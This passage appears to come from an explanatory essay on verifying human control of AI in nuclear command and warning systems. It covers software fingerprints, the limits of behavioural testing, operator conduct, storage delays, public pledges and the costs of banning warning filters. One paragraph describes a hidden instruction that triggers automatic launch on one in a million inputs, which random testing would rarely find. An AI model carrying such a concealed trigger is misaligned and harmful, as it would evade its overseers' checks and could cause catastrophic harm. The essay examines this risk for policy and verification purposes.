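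Under permanent monitoring, an inspector could check whether anyone had altered a program by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program, with that of an approved version. But the inspector would have to trust the computer that calculated the code and know that no other computer could send a launch order. Proving both would require access to much of the command network, which would also show a rival how to attack it.

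Testing the program's behaviour would not rule out automatic launch either. Suppose a hidden instruction activates automatic launch for one in every million possible inputs. An inspector who tried 10,000 inputs at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Even the owner of a machine-learning model may be unable to find such behaviour by reading the code, because the model's internal values do not form written rules.

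Human control is harder still to verify because it depends on conduct as well as equipment. An inspector might see two officers and two keys but could not tell whether those officers would question a warning in a crisis. Observing an exercise would not settle this, because the officers might behave differently when watched.

The most useful measures are therefore those that work even if the rival cheats. Independent sensor feeds, better tests and operator training make a state's own mistakes less likely whatever others do. A government can have its own auditors check these measures and keep the details secret. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI. This would reassure rivals somewhat if they could read the reports, although they would have to take much of the content on trust.

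Physical arrangements can also limit what software can do. If crews need two days to take warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles, no faulty program can launch those missiles within minutes. This protection does not depend on knowing what any computer contains, and satellites may be able to detect vehicles leaving the storage site. In a crisis, however, both sides might hurry to load their missiles.

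Public promises are weaker than these measures, but they give officers and legislators a standard to cite against a risky proposal. They also make a later change of policy more noticeable. If the United States had openly withdrawn its 2022 commitment, for example, the change would have been easier to notice. Officers and legislators can more easily defend a promise to keep human control of the launch decision than a vague promise to use AI responsibly.

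### What strict limits could cost

The strongest argument against a general ban is that existing systems are dangerous. A faulty 46-cent chip and poor message checks caused the false alarms of June 1980, with no machine learning involved. If better software can reject false alarms, find failing equipment or stop an intruder, banning it would also harm people, even though nobody could identify the accident the software would have prevented.

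A broad ban could even remove the rule-based programs in the American warning system, which some specialists count as AI. Without them, officers would have to combine large amounts of sensor data by hand and have less time to question it. In the resolution that demanded human control, the General Assembly also called for research into using AI to verify disarmament.

Whether a new warning tool is worth its risks depends on how many errors it removes and how many it adds. Suppose the present system produces one dangerous false alarm every 30 years, and a new filter would remove half of them. The filter would reduce the total as long as its own faults caused a dangerous alarm less than once every 60 years. If its faults caused one every 100 years, the total would fall by a fifth, but if they caused one every 40 years, it would rise by a quarter.

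It is hard to tell these cases apart. Engineers can replay recorded false alarms and learn fairly soon how many the filter catches. But they would need about 180 years of operation without a new fault caused by the filter to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that such faults occur less than once in 60 years. Supporters of a filter will therefore usually have better evidence of its benefits than anyone has of its dangers. This justifies caution, especially with software that officers cannot check or switch off.

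Limiting what AI is allowed to do would preserve more of its benefits than banning it. Maintenance programs could continue, with technicians checking their advice in peacetime. A warning program could flag a disagreement between two displays but have no power to confirm an attack. It could still be wrong and lead officers to dismiss a real attack. A state whose submarines could retaliate the next day might accept that risk in return for fewer false alarms, but the risk would be much harder to accept for a state that depended on launching its missiles before they were destroyed.
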